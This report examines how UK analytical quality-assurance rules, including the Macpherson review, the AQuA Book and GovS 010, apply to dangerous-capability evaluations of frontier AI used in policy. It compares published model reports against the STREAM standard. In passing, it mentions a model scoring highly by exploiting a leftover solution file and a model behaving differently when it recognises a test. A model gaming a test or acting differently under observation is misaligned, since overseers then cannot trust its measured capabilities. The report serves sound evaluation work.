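# Applying government quality-assurance standards to frontier AI evaluation results used in policy

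## Evaluation results, policy decisions and analytical assurance

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the model's ability to act on its own in ways its operators did not intend. Developers test their most capable ("frontier") AI models and publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. The UK and US governments run their own tests through the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Private firms and non-profit evaluators also run some tests, usually by agreement with a developer or a government.

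Governments now act on the results of frontier AI evaluations. They have also spent decades learning, mostly from failures, how to check an analysis before anyone relies on it. The practices that ensure an analysis is fit for the way it is used are called analytical assurance. Officials developed them while working on rail franchises, pension costs and epidemic forecasts, well before anyone tested whether an AI model could break into a network.

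### Four forms of evaluation

In a question benchmark, the evaluator asks the AI model a fixed set of questions, for example on why a laboratory procedure failed, and marks the answers against a key. Benchmarks are cheap, easy to repeat, and give a simple percentage score. They measure the knowledge in the model's written answers, which may not closely reflect what a person could do in practice with that knowledge.

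In an agent task, the evaluator gives the AI model a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line on an isolated network, and lets it work through many steps alone. A cyber task might consist of breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server and retrieving a hidden string of text. A script checks the string and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Results depend heavily on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and other means used to get the model's best performance. A model that fails a task with a small computing budget might pass with a larger one.

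In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to work with either an AI model or ordinary resources such as a search engine, then measure the uplift, which is the difference in how far the two groups get. Of all the forms of evaluation, this comes closest to measuring what policymakers worry about, which is how much an AI model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. But the studies are slow and expensive, participants have to work on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and newer models may have replaced the one under test before the results are in.

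In expert red-teaming, specialists in fields such as virology or network intrusion probe the AI model however they like and write up what they find. They can find abilities that nobody thought to write a test question about. However, their findings rest mostly on judgement, and a second team might judge differently.

### From a score to a decision

In a hypothetical cyber evaluation, an AI model attempts each of 40 agent tasks 5 times and succeeds in 26 of the 200 attempts, or 13%. Before the test, officials set a decision threshold of 20%, the result at which a stated decision would change. The model's result is below the threshold, so the decision stays the same.

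The arithmetic is simple, but interpreting the result takes several steps, any of which can fail. The first is to infer capability from the count, concluding that the AI model succeeds about 13% of the time on tasks of this kind. That holds only if the scoring script worked, the tasks resemble the attacks that matter, and the elicitation brought out something close to the AI model's best performance. A low score can mean that the AI model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, and the results table would look the same in either case.

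The next step is a claim about risk, and the 26 successes are only part of the evidence for it. The risk also depends on who would have access to the AI model, what safeguards would hinder attackers, what the same attackers could already do without the model, and how good the defences they would face are. The policy decision comes after the risk claim and also involves considerations of cost and legal power. A government may do nothing, negotiate extra safeguards with the developer, warn the operators of infrastructure, or restrict an AI model's distribution, as the US government did with an export-control directive in June 2026.

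The minister or senior official at the end of this chain sees a sentence or two and cannot practically read 200 transcripts. Governments have often been in the same position with analytical models, the methods that turn inputs into estimates for a decision. Current British practice was shaped by one serious failure in the use of such a model.

### The West Coast franchise and the Macpherson review

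In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport ran a competition to operate passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line. The companies that hold such franchises have little capital of their own, so the department sometimes makes a bidder's parent group commit a loan to protect against insolvency, with larger loans for riskier bids. On 15 August the department announced that it intended to award the franchise to the bidder First. On 3 October the Secretary of State announced that the competition was cancelled.

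The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), written by the department's lead non-executive board member, traced the collapse to how officials had sized the loans. They used a model containing 500 economic scenarios, which the department had built to calibrate a different part of the franchise contract. Members of the project team knew early on that the model was not meant for sizing loans and that bidders might challenge it if they saw it. The department used it anyway and gave bidders a simplified look-up table in place of the model.

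Two technical flaws followed. First, officials read outputs in 2010 prices as ordinary cash figures, which understated the loans by nearly 50%. Second, the analytical model assumed that passenger revenue responds to national income with an elasticity of 1.4, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8. Ernst & Young, the accountancy firm assisting the inquiry, estimated that with the higher elasticity the loans actually demanded could have left the default rate at about 30%, compared with the department's target of 4.4%.

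The committee that set the loans then departed from the department's published method. It chose the sums, £190 million for First and £40 million for its rival Virgin, on its own view of how much capital was appropriate. The briefing paper for the minister nevertheless stated that officials had calculated the loan to hold the probability of default at 4.4%. She approved the award, and nothing in the paper would have let her notice that the committee had not followed the method it described. This is the part of the case most relevant to evaluation results.

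Internal and external reviewers had identified significant risks, but the pressure to finish on time outweighed their concerns. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) listed unclear roles, ineffective governance and inadequate quality assurance among the causes. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that reimbursing the four bidders would cost the government an estimated £40 million.

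The Treasury soon began a wider review of how the whole of government produces and uses analytical models, as the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) recounts. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, led the review, which was published in March 2013 as HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013). Departments reported just under 500 "business critical" models, meaning those that drive major funding decisions, that a department needs to carry out its business plan, or whose errors could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Nearly all had some testing by their developers, internal peer review and version control. About a third had been formally audited. Science-based models tended to have the most extensive checks, especially external peer review. These figures show which checks existed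 in late 2012, and the review team deliberately did not judge whether they were right for any particular case.

Macpherson made eight recommendations, including that every business-critical analytical model should have quality assurance suited to the risks of its use. If there isn't enough time for this, officials should say so openly. One named senior person should be responsible for the model throughout its life. Any important submission that relies on the model's results should summarise the checks behind them and confirm that they are being used appropriately. This requirement directly addresses the West Coast failure, since an official who has to write down how a number was produced, and get the responsible person's agreement, will find it harder to pass on a false account out of habit or haste.

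### The AQuA Book

Another recommendation was for a cross-departmental working group to spread good practice. The group's main product was the Aqua Book (short for Analytical Quality Assurance), published in 2015. According to the National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023), it introduced guidance across government on producing high-quality analysis. After a parliamentary committee asked for clearer principles, the UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) added instructions on publishing lists of business-critical analytical models. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is a full second edition. Its fifteen contributors, who included statisticians, economists, data scientists and actuaries, reorganised the text around the life of a project, from first conversation to sign-off, as one of them explained in the Government Actuary's Department's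 *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025).

The second edition rests on a few principles. Assurance should be proportionate to the risk attached to the intended use and the complexity of the analysis. It should run throughout development, because a reviewer who first sees the work when it is finished can do little about a badly posed question. Any analysis has uncertainty in its inputs and outputs, so analysts have to deal with it at every stage. Checking has to cover both verification and validation.

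Verification is checking that the analysis was carried out correctly and to its specification. Validation is checking that the analysis is right for its intended use. The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), the general standard for government analysis, makes the same distinction. In the West Coast rail franchise competition, reading 2010 prices as cash was the kind of error verification is meant to catch. Using an analytical model designed for another part of the contract was a validation failure, which correct arithmetic would not have fixed. Macpherson's team found that only some departments' guidance distinguished between the two.

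The invented cyber evaluation shows how a result can pass verification and still not be the right measure for a policy decision. Verification would include re-running the scoring script and confirming that there were 26 successes in 200 attempts. Even if that count is correct, the successes could be concentrated in as few as 6 of the 40 tasks or spread across as many as 26. The share of tasks that the AI model solved at least once could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 65%, with the same headline rate of 13%. The rate per attempt is a sensible measure for an attacker who gets one try. For an attacker who can keep trying, the share of tasks solved at least once matters more, and the same 200 attempts could put that share above or below a 20% threshold. Checking whether officials had the right measure is part of validation.

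(The word has other meanings nearby. In machine learning, "validation" often means testing on data held back from training. Banks speak of independent validation, in which people who did not build an analytical model test and challenge it.)

The second edition also keeps a mnemonic, RIGOUR, for questions that analysts should put to their own work:

- Repeatable: the same inputs and constraints should give the expected results. The Government Analysis Function allows for methods with an element of chance, where exact matches are not to be expected. That matters for AI models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time.
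- Independent: the analysis is as free as possible of prejudice and bias, and balances the views of stakeholders and experts. A developer testing a product it hopes to sell has an obvious difficulty here.
- Grounded in reality: analyst and customer keep connecting the work to its real consequences. In an evaluation, that means asking what a solved task would correspond to outside the test.
- Objective: outside challenge reduces bias and makes clear how to interpret the results.
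- Uncertainty-managed: analysts identify, manage and communicate uncertainty all the way through.
- Robust: the results are free of error, within the remaining uncertainty and the limitations that everyone has accepted.

Parts of the list overlap ("independent" is hard to separate from "objective"), and the Government Analysis Function offers it only as an aid that some users find helpful.

The AQuA Book uses "shall" for requirements that apply in all circumstances and "should" for recommendations on a comply-or-explain basis, which a team may depart from if it gives its reasons. The requirements are fairly few. All analysis shall be assured, and the person who checks it shall be separate from the person who did it. There shall be documentation for users, even if the only user is the analyst, and the analyst shall describe any limitations on using the results. Most of the rest is "should",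 including the principle of proportionality. An evaluation team working to these rules would therefore have to get a second person to check a result, however small the test, but would have a good deal of choice about how thorough the check needs to be.

### Two neighbouring traditions

Codes for official statistics address a different worry, that governments will pick the figures that suit them or time their release for advantage. Britain gave its code a legal basis in 2007, when public trust in official figures was low, and created the UK Statistics Authority to maintain it. Such codes work largely by taking certain decisions away from politicians. The UK government's analysis standard notes that chief statisticians and heads of profession have sole authority over methods and over the content and timing of statistical releases. Producers of other kinds of analysis may adopt the code voluntarily.

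Model risk management in banking grew out of losses. Banks use models to price assets, grant credit and decide how much capital to hold, and a model that is wrong, or used for something it wasn't designed to do, can cost a great deal before anyone notices. People who build a model or profit from its results are badly placed to find its faults. In 2011, American bank supervisors issued joint guidance on model risk that centred on independent validation.

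### Whom the AQuA Book binds

The AQuA Book is guidance, and its authority comes from a chain of other documents. *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook on handling public funds, makes a set of "functional standards" mandatory for central departments and their arm's length bodies, as the UK government's *Handbook for Standard managers* explains. The standards have applied since September 2021, according to the UK government's *Using of functional standards*, a guide for auditors. Under one of them, the analysis standard GovS 010, departments "should" follow the AQuA Book's detailed guidance. Even a "shall" in the AQuA Book therefore applies on a comply-or-explain basis. The accounting officer, usually a department's most senior official, would have to do the explaining, because they answer to Parliament for the use of public money and are also accountable for having proper assurance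 in place.

Government standards for analysis apply to UK AISI, which is part of a government department. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. GovS 010 covers all analysis carried out within government or on its behalf, whatever the technique and whether or not the results are published. The Government Analysis Function defines analysis just as broadly, including scientific, technical and engineering research for use in decisions. In a ministerial letter, the UK government described the institute's job as building scientific evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe.

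On its plain wording, the standard covers any evaluation that UK AISI carries out to inform ministers or the public, and through the standard the AQuA Book applies too. It is less clear whether the standard covers a private note that helps a developer repair a safeguard, since no government decision may depend on it. National security is an accepted reason for leaving an analytical model off a department's public list, but the rule that all analysis shall be assured has no such exception.

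AI developers, CAISI and other foreign government bodies have no such obligation. The Government Analysis Function would like analysts of all backgrounds to use the book, but a developer breaches no obligation if its model report falls short of it. The comparison is still worth making because these reports feed into the same decisions.

When a British government department commissions outside work, it remains accountable for meeting the AQuA Book's requirements, so they apply indirectly to a contractor that builds cyber tasks for UK AISI. This accountability does not cover a developer's published model report, which no department commissioned. But an official who interprets a developer's 13% figure and puts it into advice for a minister is doing analysis, as the Government Analysis Function defines it. The duty to have that advice checked begins at that point, even if the official had no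 say in how the developer ran the test.

### AI as the tool and AI as the thing measured

The 2025 edition has passages on AI in almost every chapter, but most of them are not the ones that matter for evaluations, because they address departments that use AI to produce their analysis. The Government Analysis Function treats AI as one kind of "black box", a method whose inner workings analysts cannot readily see. It therefore advises departments on checking the quality of training data, deciding when to retrain, and watching for a decline in performance as conditions change from those in the data. A department forecasting benefit claims with machine learning needs all of this advice.

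In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the AI model is the object under study, much as the railway was in 2012. The evaluators' choice of tasks, elicitation, scoring rule, and inference from 26 successes to a statement about risk correspond to the department's loan calculation. These need verification and validation, and the general chapters of the AQuA Book apply to them more directly than the AI passages do. The exception is an evaluation in which a second AI model does some of the work, such as grading long written answers that no script can mark. That grader is an analytical tool in the Government Analysis Function's sense, and its errors directly affect the score.

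## What evaluation guidance asks for and what published reports contain

The AQuA Book covers every kind of government analysis, so it does not explain what counts as proper documentation or a repeatable result for AI models. Since the start of 2026, several governments have tried to address this with guidance for people who test AI models. Nearly all of the guidance is voluntary, and it covers question benchmarks much more fully than agent tasks, uplift studies or red-teaming.

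### Guidance from governments

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft set of voluntary US practices for automated benchmarks, in which a script or a second AI model marks the answers. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three groups: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The main audience is technical staff at organisations that test AI systems.

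NIST has been busy with neighbouring subjects since then. In July NIST released draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, and in August NIST (2026) announced a general framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. NIST has also published a statistical method for stating the uncertainty in benchmark scores. The draft with most bearing on dangerous capabilities is the newest. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency opened a consultation on how to measure uplift, which runs until 22 February. (That notice calls the centre CAISSI, where the January one had CAISI.)

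*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an agreed international text. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of government bodies from nine countries, including Britain and the United States, and the European Union. It completed the document, its first on best practice, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft then, since the Network's references link to the January version.

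The Network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It advises them to write down first why they are doing the evaluation and what concept they mean to measure, and then to check whether the benchmark measures it. If a second AI model does the marking, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. They should keep full logs, record the version tested and every setting, run each item several times, and report a measure of uncertainty with the result. They should also read transcripts, because a table of scores would not show whether a model scored highly by finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a test.

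The most concrete advice concerns elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score stops rising, and then reports that score, has partly fitted the prompts to the questions. The Network therefore asks evaluators to divide the items into three sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30%, unseen during tuning, for the reported result. In the invented cyber evaluation, this split would leave only 8 to 12 of the 40 tasks for the headline figure, or 40 to 60 attempts instead of 200. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a team with only 40 tasks would probably do better to tune on tasks from somewhere else. A reader who sees "26 successes in 200 attempts" needs to know whether the team used those tasks to improve its prompts.

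However, a cyber evaluation of that kind is outside the document's formal scope because the Network excludes agent tasks, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to them. It also excludes human uplift studies, red-teaming, expert assessment of specialised skills, and tests of how an AI model tends to behave. Nor does the document cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results. These two exclusions matter just as much for policy, because dangerous-capability evaluations are often purpose-built and a minister usually relies on the inference from a score to a statement about risk. The Network may cover some of these areas in later publications.

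ISED, the federal department that houses Canada's AI safety institute, addresses publication in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guidance's default is to disclose as much as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should report the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact AI model and its settings, the uncertainty and other limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest.

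ISED accepts three reasons for withholding material. A dataset may contain dangerous information, a record of successful attacks on safeguards may help attackers, and published questions may end up in the training data of later AI models, which would make the test useless. Even then, evaluators should explain how they built and checked the dataset, with made-up examples if necessary.

Of these texts, only the European one has legal force behind it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way of complying. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that a score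 should reflect the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, that it should hold outside test conditions, and that other people should be able to obtain it again. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way.

NIST's drafts, the Network's document and the Canadian advice are not binding. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

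### The STREAM reporting standard

To find out how far published reports live up to advice like this, someone has to turn it into items that a reader can mark. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, did so for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its authors work at research groups and evaluators such as GovAI, METR and SecureBio, and they revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

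- Threat relevance (3 criteria): which capability and which kind of attacker the test concerns, what scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): the number and format of the questions, where the answer key came from, who or what did the marking, and how well the markers agreed.
- Elicitation (3): the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
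- Performance (3): summary scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- Baselines (5): how human experts did on the same test or, failing that, some other point of comparison.
- Interpretation (5): the overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts of near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

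For each criterion a report earns half a point if it gives a stated minimum, a full point if it adds certain further details, and otherwise nothing. Take the criterion on what a score would show. The minimum is to state whether the result could be strong evidence that the AI model has or lacks the capability. Full credit requires the actual score ranges, a reason for choosing them, and whether the evaluators fixed them before or after running the test. In the invented evaluation, officials fixed the 20% threshold in advance, which is half the battle, but a report that never explained why they chose 20% would fall short of full credit. (STREAM does not formally cover cyber tests. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.)

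Everything has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Under third-party attestation, however, a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if the report confirms that it has shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them.

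STREAM grades reporting, not the quality of the test. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard if it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether an AI model is safe. Some criteria work much like the AQuA Book's comply-or-explain rule. For example, a developer that never compared its automated grader with human markers can still get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why. This is sensible for a disclosure standard because it rewards developers for disclosing gaps. But officials would be wrong to treat a high STREAM score as a sign that the analysis was verified and validated.

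### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were released between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little to compare.

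For most of the tests, two analysts marked the report separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The authors sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so the exercise measures reports against their own idea of good reporting. They accept that reasonable observers could mark some items differently.

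They reduced the 28 criteria to 23 by counting alternatives (such as human or automated marking) once. For 16 of these, at least one report gave at least the minimum for one of its tests, and for 8, at least one report earned full credit. No report met the other 7. These totals use the best example of each criterion across the three reports, so they overstate how well each report did. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and another of its tests met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

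Much of the variation looks easy to fix, because one company had often published what another left out. All three companies used some version of the same virology test, though OpenAI used an easier format than the one the test's makers later recommended. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, but it omitted the human experts' scores, which the other two included. Reed and colleagues found expert scores for the six tests in Google's chart and added them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it performed at about expert level.

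The seven criteria that no report met are more troubling. They included providing a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what would falsify the conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a test with 33 private questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, even in redacted form. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, which have quite different implications for risk.

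A falsification condition states which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. It works like a decision threshold but may combine several tests. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither report stated how the results would combine to produce a higher rating. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether the company would have found the risk acceptable whatever the scores. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the science is unsettled and that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would change its conclusion, and give reasons if it later revises that set.

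These findings are dated, since the three AI models are now far behind the current frontier. Reed and colleagues also cautioned that three reports from a few months might not be representative, and they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. No STREAM scores for 2026 reports appear to be public, so it is hard to say how much has changed.

A 2026 case suggests that more evaluation material is public than before, but that outsiders still cannot check the main claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview that April. The public could read a technical report, an updated risk assessment, and independent evaluations by UK AISI and by a centre at the Alan Turing Institute. However, Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk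 report, and its capability evaluations relied substantially on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure observable at the time.

### Evidence from a wider set of results

STREAM covers a narrow field in depth. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider field in less depth, gathering 101,955 published results, for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, into one database. Most of these benchmarks do not concern weapons or cyber-attacks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked whether each record had the minimum information needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the AI model's answers vary.

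At least one such item was missing in 96.5% of cases. Every record for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation's plan and limits. For 180 pairings of AI model and benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported results. The third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic items on average, while the developers' contained none. In the documentation of the benchmarks themselves, a median of 10.7% of the desired fields were filled in. No benchmark record linked to a preregistration, meaning a plan that the evaluators had fixed before the test.

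Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairings had a result from only one party, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, and any of those scores could have ended up in a ministerial briefing.

The data come from leaderboards, format converters and volunteers, so a setting missing from the database may still appear in a document that nobody entered. The share also depends on which results are in the collection. The live version of the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* has grown to 134,652 results, of which 78% leave at least one setup item undisclosed. That is better than 96.5%, but 92% of the results now come from third parties, so the difference is weak evidence that developers have improved.

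Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on transparency in general rather than scoring evaluation results, so a company may score badly for not disclosing information unrelated to dangerous-capability evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score was 40 out of 100, 9 points lower than a year earlier on one measure, and that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. The overlap finding is directly relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, because an AI model that was trained on the test questions may appear more capable than it is.

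### The case for withholding details

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue from evidence of this kind that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". Machine-learning researchers who report a score on a standard image test usually release their code and data, but a developer that concludes an AI model poses no serious risk of helping someone build a weapon may publish only a paragraph of prose. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require reproducible evidence for such claims. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, qualified outsiders would review it in confidence. If even that is impossible, whoever made the claim would have to weaken it.

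There are serious reasons not to publish evaluations in full, and the Canadian guidance accepts most of them. Tests for the gravest dangers can contain information that would help people cause harm, such as a complete set of questions and model answers on modifying a pathogen, or a working method for getting past an AI model's safeguards. Publication can also spoil a test for future use, and elicitation methods may have commercial value.

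Security concerns account for only part of what is missing. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity specialists and people familiar with the companies' testing, and changed or removed criteria that these people flagged as potentially sensitive. The remaining criteria mostly ask for harmless information. A confidence interval, a count of test runs or an expert baseline would give an attacker very little help, and neither, usually, would a statement of which scores would have changed the company's conclusion. Sample questions are more sensitive, but OpenAI published redacted ones for a biological test in 2024. Reports could have earned credit for full elicitation details through third-party attestation, but none of the three did. Haste and habit may explain some of the gaps as well as secrecy does.

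The inversion is harder to establish. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of different kinds of claim, from "high" for standard machine learning down to "near zero" for a model report's conclusions on systemic risk, but these ratings are judgements, not measurements. They rate ordinary capability benchmarks "moderate", which seems generous given that 96.5% of records are missing a setting. Reuel and colleagues also found that developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. However, outsiders can run most of those safety benchmarks, but not a company's private bioweapons test. The evidence supports the more modest claim that outsiders usually cannot reproduce the results behind the most serious safety conclusions, though low-stakes results may not be much easier to reproduce.

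The AQuA Book requires a separate checker, who can work in private, so public reproducibility is not quite the right standard for a government that has to act on such a result. A developer could withhold every question from the public and still meet this requirement if a competent outsider had examined the test and stated what they checked. The developer would not meet it if nobody outside the company saw the details, or if readers had to guess whether anyone did.

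The table below compares the AQuA Book's rules and principles with the guidance for evaluators and the contents of published reports. Its last column relies mainly on the three reports from spring 2025 and the results in Evaluation Cards, so some recent model reports may do better.

| AQuA Book | What evaluation guidance asks for | What reports usually give |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the analyst checks every analysis (requirement) | ISED wants conflicts of interest disclosed, and the Network wants human checks on a sample of automated marks. Neither sets up a separate checker for the whole evaluation. | A single party's figures: Reuel and colleagues found no second report for 98.2% of pairings of AI model and benchmark. |
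| Users have documentation (requirement) | Purpose, method, version tested, settings and scoring rules | Scores, with little else. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired fields filled in. |
| The analyst describes limitations on using the results (requirement) | Caveats on interpretation and, under STREAM, major differences between the test and the real threat | General warnings, such as OpenAI's statement that evaluations give a lower bound on capability. None of the three reports gave full elicitation details. |
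| The analysis is right for its intended use (validation) | A defined concept, reasons why the test measures it and, under the EU code, external validity | A description of the topic. None of the three reports showed a sample question. |
| The same inputs give the expected results ("repeatable" in RIGOUR) | Full logs and settings and, under the EU code, reproducibility | At least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of results |
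| Analysts manage and communicate uncertainty (principle) | Confidence intervals or a similar measure | Uneven. On the shared virology test, Google gave labelled intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not. |
| Analyst and customer connect the work to its real consequences ("grounded in reality" in RIGOUR) | Under STREAM, the threat in question and the results that would overturn the conclusion | Thresholds for single tests in some cases. None of the three reports gave conditions for changing the overall conclusion. |
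| Assurance is proportionate to the risk of the intended use (principle) | ISED wants disclosure in proportion to an AI system's potential impact. | Often the reverse, in the judgement of Vishwarupe and colleagues |

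## Commissioning the evaluation: question, risk level and roles

None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues assessed specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Nobody can set such a threshold convincingly once the scores are in, because it is easy to pick one that a known result clears. Under the AQuA Book, setting it belongs in the first stage of a project, engagement and scoping. The commissioner, who wants the analysis, and the analyst, who will do it, agree what it is for. The analyst then records the agreement in a specification, which the Government Analysis Function advises the commissioner to sign.

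### The specification

In the invented cyber evaluation, a developer wants to release an AI model to the public, and a government department, which we assume has the legal power, has to decide whether to allow it. The evaluation consists of 40 tasks with 5 attempts at each.

The department starts the specification by writing down the two possible decisions, which are general release or release only to vetted customers until the developer adds safeguards. If the brief were only to "assess the AI model's cyber capabilities", the analyst could run almost any test, and no result would oblige anyone to act. If officials would make the same decision whatever the score, they don't need this evaluation. Similarly, organisations using the general framework that NIST drafted in August 2026 set out their objectives before they choose what to measure, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

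The question then narrows the decision to something a test can answer, in this case how often this version of the AI model, with its safeguards off and a fixed computing budget, succeeds in a single attempt at tasks of this kind. The department chose the rate per attempt because it is mainly worried about attackers whom defenders would probably notice after one failure. The question has to fix the computing budget because the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit changes the measured capability (*Updates on AISI's work*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to list what their definition leaves out. The definition used here leaves out attacks that depend on deceiving people.

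Under the department's rule, general release is acceptable only if the upper bound on the AI model's success rate is below 20%. The upper bound is the top of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results. The department uses this bound because the 200 attempts are a sample, so the true rate could be higher than the observed one. An observed rate of 19% would therefore fail. The department also records why it chose 20%. Its security advisers judged that an AI model below this rate would add little to the free tools attackers already have. Recording this judgement gives other people a chance to dispute it before the results arrive.

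The department might mistakenly allow the release of an AI model whose true success rate is 20% or more, or restrict one whose true rate is lower. The Government Analysis Function asks commissioners to say, if they can, how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. This department considers wrongful release the worse mistake. Using the top of a 95% interval limits the chance of allowing the release of a model whose true rate is exactly 20% to about 2.5%.

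This caution increases the risk of wrongly restricting an AI model. If all 200 attempts were independent, the department would wrongly restrict a model with a true rate of 10% about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15%, also under the threshold, about 60% of the time. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and both figures rise once the analyst allows for this. A commissioner should see numbers like these before signing. Lowering them requires either paying for more tasks or accepting a greater risk of wrongful release, and the analyst should not make that choice.

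The last item is the deadline, which has to include time for checking. The completed specification might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allow general release, or limit the AI model to vetted customers until the developer adds safeguards |
| Question | How often does the release version, with safeguards off and a fixed computing budget, succeed in a single attempt at tasks of this kind? |
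| Test | 40 cyber tasks, 5 attempts at each, 200 attempts in all |
| Left out | Attacks that depend on deceiving people; the strength of the safeguards |
| Decision threshold | General release only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is below 20% |
| Tolerable error: wrongful release | A chance of about 2.5% at most, for a true rate of 20% |
| Tolerable error: wrongful restriction | Accepted as the lesser mistake, provided that a second round of testing follows within eight weeks |
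| Deadline | Analyst's result in week three, assurer's findings in week four, planned release in week six |
| Risk and assurance | High risk; an assurer from outside the organisation that runs the test |

The commissioner signs the specification before the first run. Under the government's analysis standard, *GovS 010* (2025), the commissioner should also approve the design before work proceeds. The design is the analyst's more detailed plan, covering the choice of tasks, the elicitation and the method for calculating the interval. With both documents in place, nobody could move the threshold unnoticed after seeing the result of 26 successes in 200. The assurer and approver later have to check the finished work against the specification.

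### Proportionality and the risk matrix

The Government Analysis Function lists ten factors for deciding how thorough the second person's check should be. Some concern the consequences of a mistake: how critical the analysis is to the department, how heavily the decision depends on it, and how it affects the public. Others concern the work: its complexity, the novelty of the method, the precision users need, and whether the analyst is reusing something built for another purpose. The rest are how long the analysis will stay in use, whether it is a repeat run, and how much money and staff time are available.

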